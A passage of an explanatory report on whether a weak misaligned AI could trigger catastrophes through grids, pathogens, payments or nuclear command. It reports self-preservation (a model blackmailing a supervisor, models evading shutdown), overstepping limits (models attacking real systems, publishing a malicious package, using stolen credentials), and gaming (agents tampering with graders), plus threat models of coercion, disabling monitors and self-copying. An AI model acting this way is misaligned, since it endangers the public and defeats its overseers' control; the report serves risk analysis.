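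It is harder to settle whether the model knew its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less prominent results. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) sensibly concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

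A similar attack had already succeeded elsewhere. In September Anthropic described four incidents in which its models got into real outside systems during hacking tests, after a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model didn't have to persuade anyone at the repository to accept the package, whereas at AISI a person had to approve the code.

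Anthropic found that Mythos 5 stopped only when it saw unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models.

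All these models were trying to finish a hacking exercise, and none showed any sign of wanting a disaster. The incidents are good evidence that a capable system with access may ignore the limits of its task, but they are little evidence of whether one would choose to trigger a lever. Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its public products would have blocked most of this behaviour, but developers' own research systems may run without those safeguards.

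### Persuasion

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than stated opinions because donors give up money.

But a donor takes little risk and breaks no rules. An engineer who disables a safety system, or a scientist who hands over a dangerous sample, would risk a career and possibly prison, and both have colleagues who might ask questions. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive in July refused, despite having much less at stake.

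An AI could approach many people and rely on the most gullible. If one employee in 1,000 would do what it asked, and it wrote to 5,000, it could expect about five to agree. But the other 4,995 would have received a suspicious request, and a single report to a security department might stop the plan. This approach works much better for scams, where a refusal does the scammer no harm, than for a plot that has to stay secret.

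### Does "weak" still describe these systems?

Deployed AI systems probably still count as weak, since they could not build their own means of mass destruction without a great deal of human labour. But a system that is weak in this sense can still outperform most people at some dangerous tasks. Few people could break into a well-secured network in five hours, and hardly any could do it for $50.

Present systems have very uneven abilities. A model that solves Zero Energy can't walk into a substation or restock a laboratory. The version of the system also matters. Members of the public get a model with filters and monitoring, while a misaligned model inside its developer's network might have fewer restrictions and better access.

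### What now holds an AI back at each lever

| Lever | Requirement that is hardest to meet | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Help from people | Leaders would have to believe a false warning and order a strike |
| Power grids | Access for a short blackout, help for a long one | An outsider can't see the grid's current condition, and keeping power off would require physical damage in many places |
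| Payment systems | Permission, or stolen credentials that substitute for it | Banks act on instructions from authorised users, and few people or programs can send large sums |
| Pathogens | Help from people | Somebody with training has to obtain and handle the material |
| Chemical plants and dams | Access | Safety controllers are often separate, passive protections ignore commands, and plant-specific knowledge is rarely public |

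These are judgements about the typical case, and a badly run plant or a careless bank could be much easier to exploit. Even meeting the hardest requirement would not be enough for a catastrophe, because a payments failure or a burst dam would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold.

General hacking skill is no longer the hardest requirement for any of the five levers. A year earlier, it might have been the hardest for grids, payment systems and chemical plants. Better models will still matter, because a skilled model can sometimes gain access itself, as Mythos 5 did with stolen credentials. But an operator can also give an AI agent access and permission in an afternoon by connecting it to the operator's controls.

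Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to push operators to give AI systems more permissions. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove all of the danger. They offer no probabilities, and their argument depends on operators continuing to grant permissions after the first serious accidents. Operators seem likely to do so for grids and payment systems, where automation saves money every day and accidents are rare. They seem much less likely to do so for nuclear launch, where leaders gain little by giving up the decision.

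## Would causing a collapse serve a misaligned AI's own goals?

Causing a collapse would usually work against a misaligned AI's own goals. AI runs on computer chips that need electricity, cooling and repair, and people still provide all three. An AI that has to keep running to achieve its goals therefore has good reason to keep power stations and chip factories working. This weakens the argument that a weak AI might cause a catastrophe, but there are exceptions. An AI might threaten a collapse as a bluff, misjudge the damage, care only about the next few hours, or do what a destructive person tells it to do.

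### Why an AI would want to survive

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract this. An AI that runs a factory and one that proves theorems have very different goals, but both would get more done if they stayed switched on and had more computers. That gives each a reason to avoid being shut down, even if it doesn't fear death. In 2012 Nick Bostrom called this pattern *instrumental convergence*, meaning that AIs with many different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones.

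Instrumental convergence gives an AI that wants to survive a reason to leave the power grid alone, although people usually cite it as a reason to worry because such an AI may also resist a shutdown. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many final goals. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if an AI's desires were random, rationality would favour choices that leave less to chance. Wrecking the economy that makes an AI's chips would leave a great deal to chance.

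### What an AI would need to survive without people

An essay from the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone today would probably doom itself too. Power stations need crews and spare parts. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains. Much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads. An AI might be able to learn it, but it couldn't be confident of that without practice. People would notice an AI practising how to run a chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

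One reader objected that the essay overlooks partial solutions an AI might find. For example, it could stockpile chips. If an AI could run on 1,000 chips and controlled 64,000, and half of the remaining chips failed every six years, it would have enough for 36 years. But the chips would be useless as soon as the power or cooling failed, so the AI would need repair crews long before it needed a chip factory.

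Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, has proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone for this kind of independence. An AI population would reach it if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain the grid, mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. The ability to do this work wouldn't be enough, because if people were still doing it when they died, the AI systems might not be able to build and deploy robots quickly enough to save the grid.

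Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI could become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20. He thinks robots still have poor hands and break down too often. He also suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this work because automating it would be profitable, and expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Lee didn't dispute Cotra's guess that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people.

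Robot production is growing fast from a very low base. TechNode (2026) puts global shipments of humanoid robots at about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (2026). But Wang reports in *Humanoid robot production surges* (2026) that only about 10 per cent of the more than 20,000 made in 2025 went into real-world use. Most of the others went to research, data collection and entertainment.

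TechNode also cites a forecast of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 by 2030, which implies growth of about 70 per cent a year. If that rate continued, total shipments would pass 20 million in 2036, close to Cotra's date. But the comparison assumes that each robot could replace a person and that none wore out, and Lee doubts both.

Robot production could grow faster if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that production would then rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of robots within a few years, although electricity generation would still take about four years to double.

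To survive a worldwide collapse, an AI would have to be able to run mines, power stations and chip factories, which would put it far beyond a weak system. A weak AI would soon stop running after such a collapse, so if it caused one anyway, the reason would probably be error, short-sightedness or a bluff that went wrong.

### An AI can need people and still kill many of them

The dilemma matters much less for smaller disasters. A burst dam in one country does no harm to an AI running in another. Even a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition could leave most people alive, and an AI that depends on tens of millions of workers doesn't need eight billion people. Causing one would still be a large risk for the AI, because only a few companies can carry out some steps in making chips.

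Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a simple bargaining model to show how far an AI's dependence protects people. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that an AI could still produce without human help. If it leaves people a share x of all resources, and that share is enough to sustain the human work it relies on, the AI keeps 1 − x and uses it at full productivity. An AI that cares nothing for people will prefer this to going it alone only if

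1 − x > θ

If people need 30 per cent of resources to be as well off as they were before AI, the AI would stop accepting such a deal once θ reached 0.7, well before it could do without people completely. For a weak AI, θ is close to zero, so people have a lot of leverage. But that leverage comes from people whose work the AI needs, such as grid engineers, and may do little for everyone else.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model natural selection among AI systems rather than bargaining. They find that if AI systems depend entirely on humans to repair them after failures, they can't drive the human population to zero, because a shrinking human population repairs fewer of them. Even so, in one simulation the human population declined and recovered only after the AI population had collapsed.

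*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a scenario in which an AI called Sable gets around this limit. Sable releases a disease while it still needs human labour. The disease kills a great many people but leaves enough alive to keep civilisation running, and AI gradually takes over the work until it no longer needs the survivors.

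Yudkowsky and Soares write in their online notes, *Resources for Part II*, that the Sable scenario isn't a prediction. Sable is also not a weak system. It has a human-like long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most importantly, Sable can control roughly how much harm its disease does. A weak AI that arranged the release of an existing pathogen would have little control over the harm, and the disease might kill the engineers who kept the AI running.

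### Threatening a disaster

An AI might gain more from threatening a disaster than from causing one. The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining during the Cold War, pointed out that a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. The target has to believe that refusing will probably lead to the disaster and that giving in will probably prevent it.

Suppose an AI threatens to black out a region unless its developer cancels a shutdown. Let q be the chance of a blackout if the developer refuses, r the chance if it gives in, D the damage from a blackout and C the cost of giving in. Ignoring everything else, the developer should give in only if

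(q − r) × D > C

Suppose D is 100, C is 20 and q is 50 per cent. If r is 10 per cent, giving in reduces the expected loss by 40, which is more than C, so the developer should give in. If the developer thinks the AI would probably attack later anyway, and puts r at 40 per cent, giving in reduces the expected loss by 10, which is less than C, so the developer should refuse. In practice C would be high, because the developer would be leaving a hostile AI running and showing other AI systems that threats work.

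A weak AI that threatened to cause a blackout would struggle to convince people that it could do so or that it would. The blackout might shut down the AI too, which makes the threat look like a bluff, although an AI facing deletion has little to lose. The AI would also have to arrange for the attack to go ahead even if its developer switched it off. A small demonstration could prove its ability, but would also show defenders what to fix.

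The AI's promise to behave afterwards would be even harder to believe. Mohseni describes a general version of this problem, in which a party growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the other side may prefer to act while it still can. People who expect an AI to become more capable have a similar reason to refuse its demands now.

Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance, in which one side takes a step that might lead to a disaster neither side wants. A weak AI could make this kind of threat more easily, because it could cause a small disruption and let people worry about how far it would spread. This is also the most likely way for a bluff to become a catastrophe.

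AI models have made threats in tests. In a 2025 experiment described by Thorstad, Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that the researchers put sixteen models in simulated workplaces of this kind. This is good evidence that a model may use coercion to avoid a shutdown. But exposing an affair takes one email and does the AI no harm, so the threat was easy to believe. A threat to black out a region would be much harder to carry out and much less believable.

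### Disrupting something to avoid a shutdown

A limited disruption suits a weak AI much better than a collapse does. An AI could disable a monitoring tool, or cause a network fault to distract staff while it copied itself to another company's computers. This would take fairly little skill and wouldn't cut off the electricity supply the AI needed. The disruption could still do serious damage if something else depended on the tool or network, as the power grid depended on FirstEnergy's alarm software in 2003.

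Models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, managed to continue between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

Much of this behaviour probably came from confusion about which instruction mattered more. When Schlatter's team told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, though only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad adds that none of the models was doing anything harmful that a shutdown would have stopped, so the test provides little evidence about how they would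 behave if they were.

A later study, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), tested ten models in a more ordinary setting. Each office computing task had an official method and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. For example, a model could tamper with the controls that were about to shut down its computer. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these. Making the official method impossible raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, but telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

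These results are fairly reassuring about AI agents in normal conditions, but less so about emergencies, when official methods are most likely to stop working. An agent that helps run a grid might follow the rules for years and then start taking shortcuts during a crisis, when a mistake would do the most damage.

### Goals that end soon

An AI has much less reason to protect the grid if its goal will soon be complete. If it only has to finish a task by Friday, a blackout on Saturday wouldn't interfere with that goal. AI Impacts accepts that its argument about suicide doesn't apply to an AI without long-term goals, but points out that such an AI would also have less reason to seek power.

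An AI with a long-term goal might be just as reckless if it expected its developer to replace it soon with a system that had different goals. Suppose it achieves one unit of its goal each day, and a risky action would gain it 10 units immediately but has a one in five chance of ending its work for good. If the AI expects to run for 30 more days, its expected loss is 6 units, so the risk is worth taking. The risk is not worth taking if it expects to run for ten years, because the expected loss is then about 730 units.

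A common idea for making AI safer is to build it with no goal of survival, as *Existential Indifference* proposes, so that it wouldn't resist a shutdown. That might remove the motive for blackmail, but it would also remove one reason for the AI to protect the systems that keep it running. The AI would then need some other reason to avoid a disaster, such as concern for people.

Short-term goals are a plausible problem for weak AI because most current agents work on tasks that end within hours or days. The models in the office study often had an incentive to break rules for the sake of one task, and none needed a long-term plan. An AI whose goal ends on Friday may not care what a blackout does after that, but it has a reason to cause one only if it gains something from the blackout before then.

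### Mistakes and side effects

A weak AI might cause a collapse because it misjudged how far the damage would spread. The spread of a power grid failure is hard to predict even with detailed data, as simulations by Yang and colleagues showed. An AI that wanted to cut power to one building might black out a region. Its interest in a working grid wouldn't stop it, because it wouldn't expect the grid to fail.

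An AI can also be wrong about whether its actions are real, as Claude Mythos 5 may have been in the July 2026 incident. An AI that thinks it is in a simulation has no reason to worry that a blackout will switch it off.

Sometimes an AI may do harm because the harm helps it finish a task. An AI responsible for a chemical plant's output might override an alarm that keeps stopping production. Lo and Zhao describe a similar, real case from a 2026 OpenAI test, in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents helped break into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, so the intrusion was probably a way to get better scores.

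This exception probably fits a weak AI best, because the AI need neither plan nor want a disaster. The OpenAI test also shows that hundreds of agents can go wrong together, which could overwhelm defenders who expect occasional, separate failures. But such harm will usually be limited, because an agent has no reason to do more damage once it has its score, and people can repair what it broke. The damage would become a catastrophe only if it kept spreading by itself, as an outbreak does, or provoked a government into a war.

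### Following a destructive person's orders

An AI that obeys a person who wants mass death may not consider its own survival. This is misuse rather than misalignment if the AI does what its user intends, but the two can overlap. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse such requests and find that it has learned to refuse only the obvious ones. The person could also provide what a weak AI lacks, such as hands, a motive and perhaps a job at a laboratory or power company.

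The most relevant recent evidence is the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility, where Claude followed a hacker's orders. But that hacker seems to have wanted data rather than a disaster, and few people want a catastrophe, as Aum Shinrikyo's leader did. Those who do can use an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In this one respect, a misaligned AI that valued its own survival might be safer than an obedient one, because it would have a reason to refuse to help them.

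## Is the capability needed for catastrophe falling over time?

The ability an AI would need to cause a catastrophe has probably fallen a little, but the evidence is poor and some well-documented trends point the other way. The best-known version of the claim that it is falling is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Moore's Law for Mad Science", which holds that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* calls the name a tongue-in-cheek reference to Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder known for his prediction about computer chips.

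Nobody has measured that IQ, so the law is only a slogan. It also doesn't distinguish between two ways an AI can reach the capability floor. A lever can become easier to set off, or the AI can improve while the floor stays still. Much of the recent progress, such as breaking into a simulated company network for about $50, is improvement in AI. But some of it also lowers the floor, because if anyone can download a model that is good at hacking, a weak AI can use that model and needs less hacking skill of its own.

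### Fragile systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because their parts interact in ways operators can't foresee and are *tightly coupled*, meaning that one failure quickly causes the next, leaving little slack or time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since cancelling one lecture doesn't stop the others. Spain's grid, which collapsed in 2025, was complex and tightly coupled. Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity, and the automatic switches protecting Spain's generators helped spread the collapse.

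Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, applies a similar idea to civilisation as a whole. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Efficiency tends to remove backups and add dependencies. If a system needs all of its N components, and they fail independently with probabilities F1 to FN, the chance that the system fails is

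1 − (1 − F1)(1 − F2)...(1 − FN)

If 50 components each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails that year is about 40 per cent. Dependencies can also be hard to see. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which the disaster had shut down.

Manheim expects companies to spend too little on preventing such failures, because a company can lose no more than its own value, however much its collapse harms others. He says his hypothesis would fail if new technology made every critical system more robust, if society became rich enough to afford plenty of backups, or if people became good at finding weaknesses in advance. He accepts that computer networks are already robust because engineers designed them to be.

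His examples make growing fragility plausible, but they don't measure a trend. Fragility also helps attackers less than it might seem, because a weakness that engineers have missed is often hidden from attackers too. Growing fragility may cause more accidental disasters without making deliberate ones much easier.

### More people with the means

The physician John Sotos modelled what happens as more people gain the means to end civilisation. In Sotos (2017), *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, E is the number of people or groups with such means, and P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. If they act independently and one use is enough, the chance that civilisation survives y years is

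C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

A civilization's median lifetime in years is about 0.7/(E × P), where E is the number of people with the means to destroy it and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If E were a million and P were one in a billion, the median would be about 700 years. If E also grew by 2 per cent a year, the median would fall to about 135 years.

Sotos puts E, the number of people able to end civilisation, at about 2 today (the leaders of the United States and Russia), but thinks biotechnology could raise it enormously. Nearly 180,000 people wrote five or more scientific papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, though he accepts that far fewer were engineering organisms. Knowing a technique also falls far short of being able to end civilisation with it. The formula shows that a tiny risk per person can add up, but nobody knows that risk, P, so the figure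 of 700 years is only an illustration.

Sotos suggests counting machines in E, the number of actors with the means to end civilisation. A company could then raise E by thousands in an afternoon by starting more copies of one AI model. But the formula assumes that these actors behave independently, and the copies would not.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The outage of 19 July 2024 shows how much can depend on one supplier. The security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's program look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st field. Releasing the update in stages could have exposed the fault while it affected few customers, but the company hadn't done so.

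Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The disruption was much wider than that share suggests because many of the affected customers ran critical services. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) lists airlines, banks, retailers, health care, emergency services and government among the sectors affected. Delta alone reportedly cancelled more than 5,500 flights in four days. GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) calls the incident potentially one of the largest IT outages in history.

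The best measurements come from hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, by testing from outside whether the hospitals' online services were responding. Of the services whose recovery they timed, 58 per cent were back within six hours, but 8 per cent took more than 48. These tests can't show whether staff found a way to keep working. Recovery was slow in some places because technicians had to repair each computer by hand. CrowdStrike reports that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

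One bad file therefore did damage that would otherwise have taken an intruder a huge number of separate break-ins. An intruder would still have needed to break into CrowdStrike's update system, which is presumably much harder than breaking into a typical customer's computer. The outage was also far from a catastrophe. Computers running Linux or macOS kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, and the update crashed machines without destroying their data. The company now releases such updates in stages and lets customers decide when to install them.

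### What a thousand attempts can do

If each attempt had a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, which can change this figure greatly.

Suppose defenders notice every failure and respond by cutting the next attempt's chance of success by 1 per cent of its current value. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts then falls to about 10 per cent, and further attempts hardly raise it. Attackers can also learn. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident, later agents found and used what an earlier agent had left behind. Repeated attempts are most dangerous when defenders don't notice the failures, because then only the attacker learns from them.

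Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same way. If 1,000 copies try the same flawed plan, the thousandth attempt adds almost nothing to the chance of success. But if the plan works, it may work everywhere they try it.

| Assumption about 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one success | Chance of 500 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 63% | Practically zero |
| Defenders learn from each failure | About 10% | Practically zero |
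| All copies succeed or fail together | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Whether similarity between AIs makes them more or less dangerous therefore depends on the means of destruction. Varied attempts are more dangerous when one success could be enough, as with starting a pandemic or a nuclear war. Copies that succeed together are more worrying when each success is a local disaster, such as a burst dam or a failed bank, and only many at once could come near a catastrophe.

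Real systems fall in between. Only some of Claude Mythos 5's runs went beyond the scope of the institute's test, while more than half of the agents in OpenAI's 2026 test helped with the same intrusion.

### What has made catastrophe harder

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. The reduction limits how bad a war could be and leaves fewer weapons to guard. It does much less to raise the minimum capability needed to cause a catastrophe, because an outsider trying to provoke a war needs to deceive the same few leaders whether they have 3,000 warheads or 30,000.

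Smallpox eradication made the virus much harder to obtain, since it no longer circulates. But countries then stopped routine vaccination, so fewer people are immune and a release could now do more harm.

After the 2003 blackout, the United States made its main grid reliability standards mandatory. Such rules make ordinary disturbances less likely to spread, but they work best against failures that engineers expect, unlike the excess voltage that brought down Spain's grid.

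The newest influence on the capability needed is AI that finds software flaws so that companies can fix them. In 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of large American technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these companies with Chinese and Russian companies that had no access. The American companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds.

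The share fell because more flaws were disclosed, while the number exploited did not change. If a company disclosed 100 flaws one year and 300 the next, and attackers exploited three each year, the share would drop from 3 per cent to 1 per cent with no fewer attacks. The study is good evidence that attackers didn't take advantage of the extra disclosures, but weaker evidence that the project has reduced attacks so far. Outside researchers also moved some of their effort to other companies' software, which may have spread the benefit.

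Finding flaws is also easier than fixing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that one researcher counted only 217 fixes after seven months, although the project had reported thousands of flaws. This can be consistent with Mosk's findings, because he studied publicly disclosed flaws. Companies often disclose a flaw only once a fix is ready, so his data may leave out many unfixed flaws.

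AI can write fixes too, but not yet reliably. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without changing how the software worked, though newer models may do better. Some tests would miss these failures because, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, a repair can stop a program from crashing without removing the underlying bug.

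For now, defenders seem to be gaining more than attackers. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, July 2026) gives figures that support this. But attackers may not have tried to exploit the other flaws yet. Defenders' gains may also reach infrastructure slowly, because an operator may have to shut down a plant to install a fix.

### Does the balance between attack and defence shift for long?

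Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes much. War deaths per person have varied widely since 1400 but show no clear long-run trend, even though weapons have changed completely. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, and hackers still haven't overwhelmed the internet. He thinks this is because attackers also have to defend themselves, so whoever invents a new weapon soon needs protection from it.

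O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, doubts that this is much comfort. War deaths are a poor measure of the balance, since strong defences can make a war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. A temporary advantage may also be enough, since a conquered people gains nothing if its conqueror later becomes vulnerable. And an AI might not need protection from some of the weapons it uses, such as a disease that can't infect it. This applies mainly to an AI that no longer needs people to keep it running.

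O'Keefe adds that the worst wars have become deadlier. One reader suggested that wars may simply involve more of the world at once, noting that the English Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the country's population but barely affected the global death rate. O'Keefe accepted the point. Another reader objected that the means to ruin the planet already exist, and that the defence so far has been to persuade people not to use them. O'Keefe replied that the balance still matters, because people have to keep AI from seizing control of those weapons. Whether they can do so is the more useful question for destructive power that already exists, because a long-run average of war deaths is little help in predicting whether a particular command system will stay under human control.

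Economic incentives may also correct shifts that favour attackers. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* gives the example of $10,000 of drones destroying a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy would pay for any defence that cost less than losing the carrier, so the more a new weapon threatens, the more its targets can justify spending on defence. This incentive is weaker when the owner doesn't bear the full loss, as with a dam whose owner may lose far less than the people downstream. The correction also takes time.

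The balance between attack and defence also depends on how much both sides invest. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, uses simple models of invasions and of attacks on software flaws. In both, extra investment by the two sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. If the models are right, AI could help a large technology company's defenders while making a small water utility less safe.

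There may be no single balance between attack and defence. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* defines the balance as the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending in one conflict, and warns that protection in one conflict can increase danger in another. In its fictional example, a country builds a wall against one neighbour, but the wall also stops disease from spreading back to a second neighbour, which can now use biological weapons more safely. It makes more sense to judge each lever separately than to ask whether AI favours attack in general.

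### The trend for each lever

| Lever | Ability needed | Main reasons | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Roughly steady, perhaps falling during a crisis | Forgeries are cheaper and more convincing, but leaders can still check a warning in several ways | Weak, because command systems are secret and there are few known attempts |
| Power grids | Falling for a short blackout, steady for a long one | More equipment accepts remote commands, but a long blackout still requires widespread physical damage | Moderate for remote control, weak for long blackouts |
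| Payment systems | Roughly steady | Banks hold far more cash than in 2001, but may give AI agents permission to pay | Good for recovery from past failures, weak for AI agents |
| Pathogens | Probably falling slowly | AI gives beginners better advice, but access and practical work remain hard | Moderate for advice, weak for the whole route |
| Chemical plants and dams | Probably falling slowly in the United States | Federal chemical security inspections ended in 2023, but passive protections still ignore commands | Weak |

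These are judgements rather than measurements, and new rules could reverse some of them. For example, new American rules on screening synthetic DNA should make one route to a pathogen harder once they take full effect.

The floor is the minimum ability required across levers, so it can fall even when the average requirement rises. For example, five levers that could each cause a catastrophe might all require an ability of 60. If the requirement rises to 75 for four of them and falls to 45 for the fifth, the average rises to 69 but the floor drops to 45.

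Attacks on payment systems, chemical plants or dams almost certainly couldn't cause a catastrophe on their own, so better security there saves lives and money but does little to raise the minimum capability an AI would need to cause one. Nuclear weapons and pathogens matter most, and the evidence for both is weak on the most important points. Counts of software fixes and exposed industrial controllers are much easier to collect, but they mainly describe other systems.
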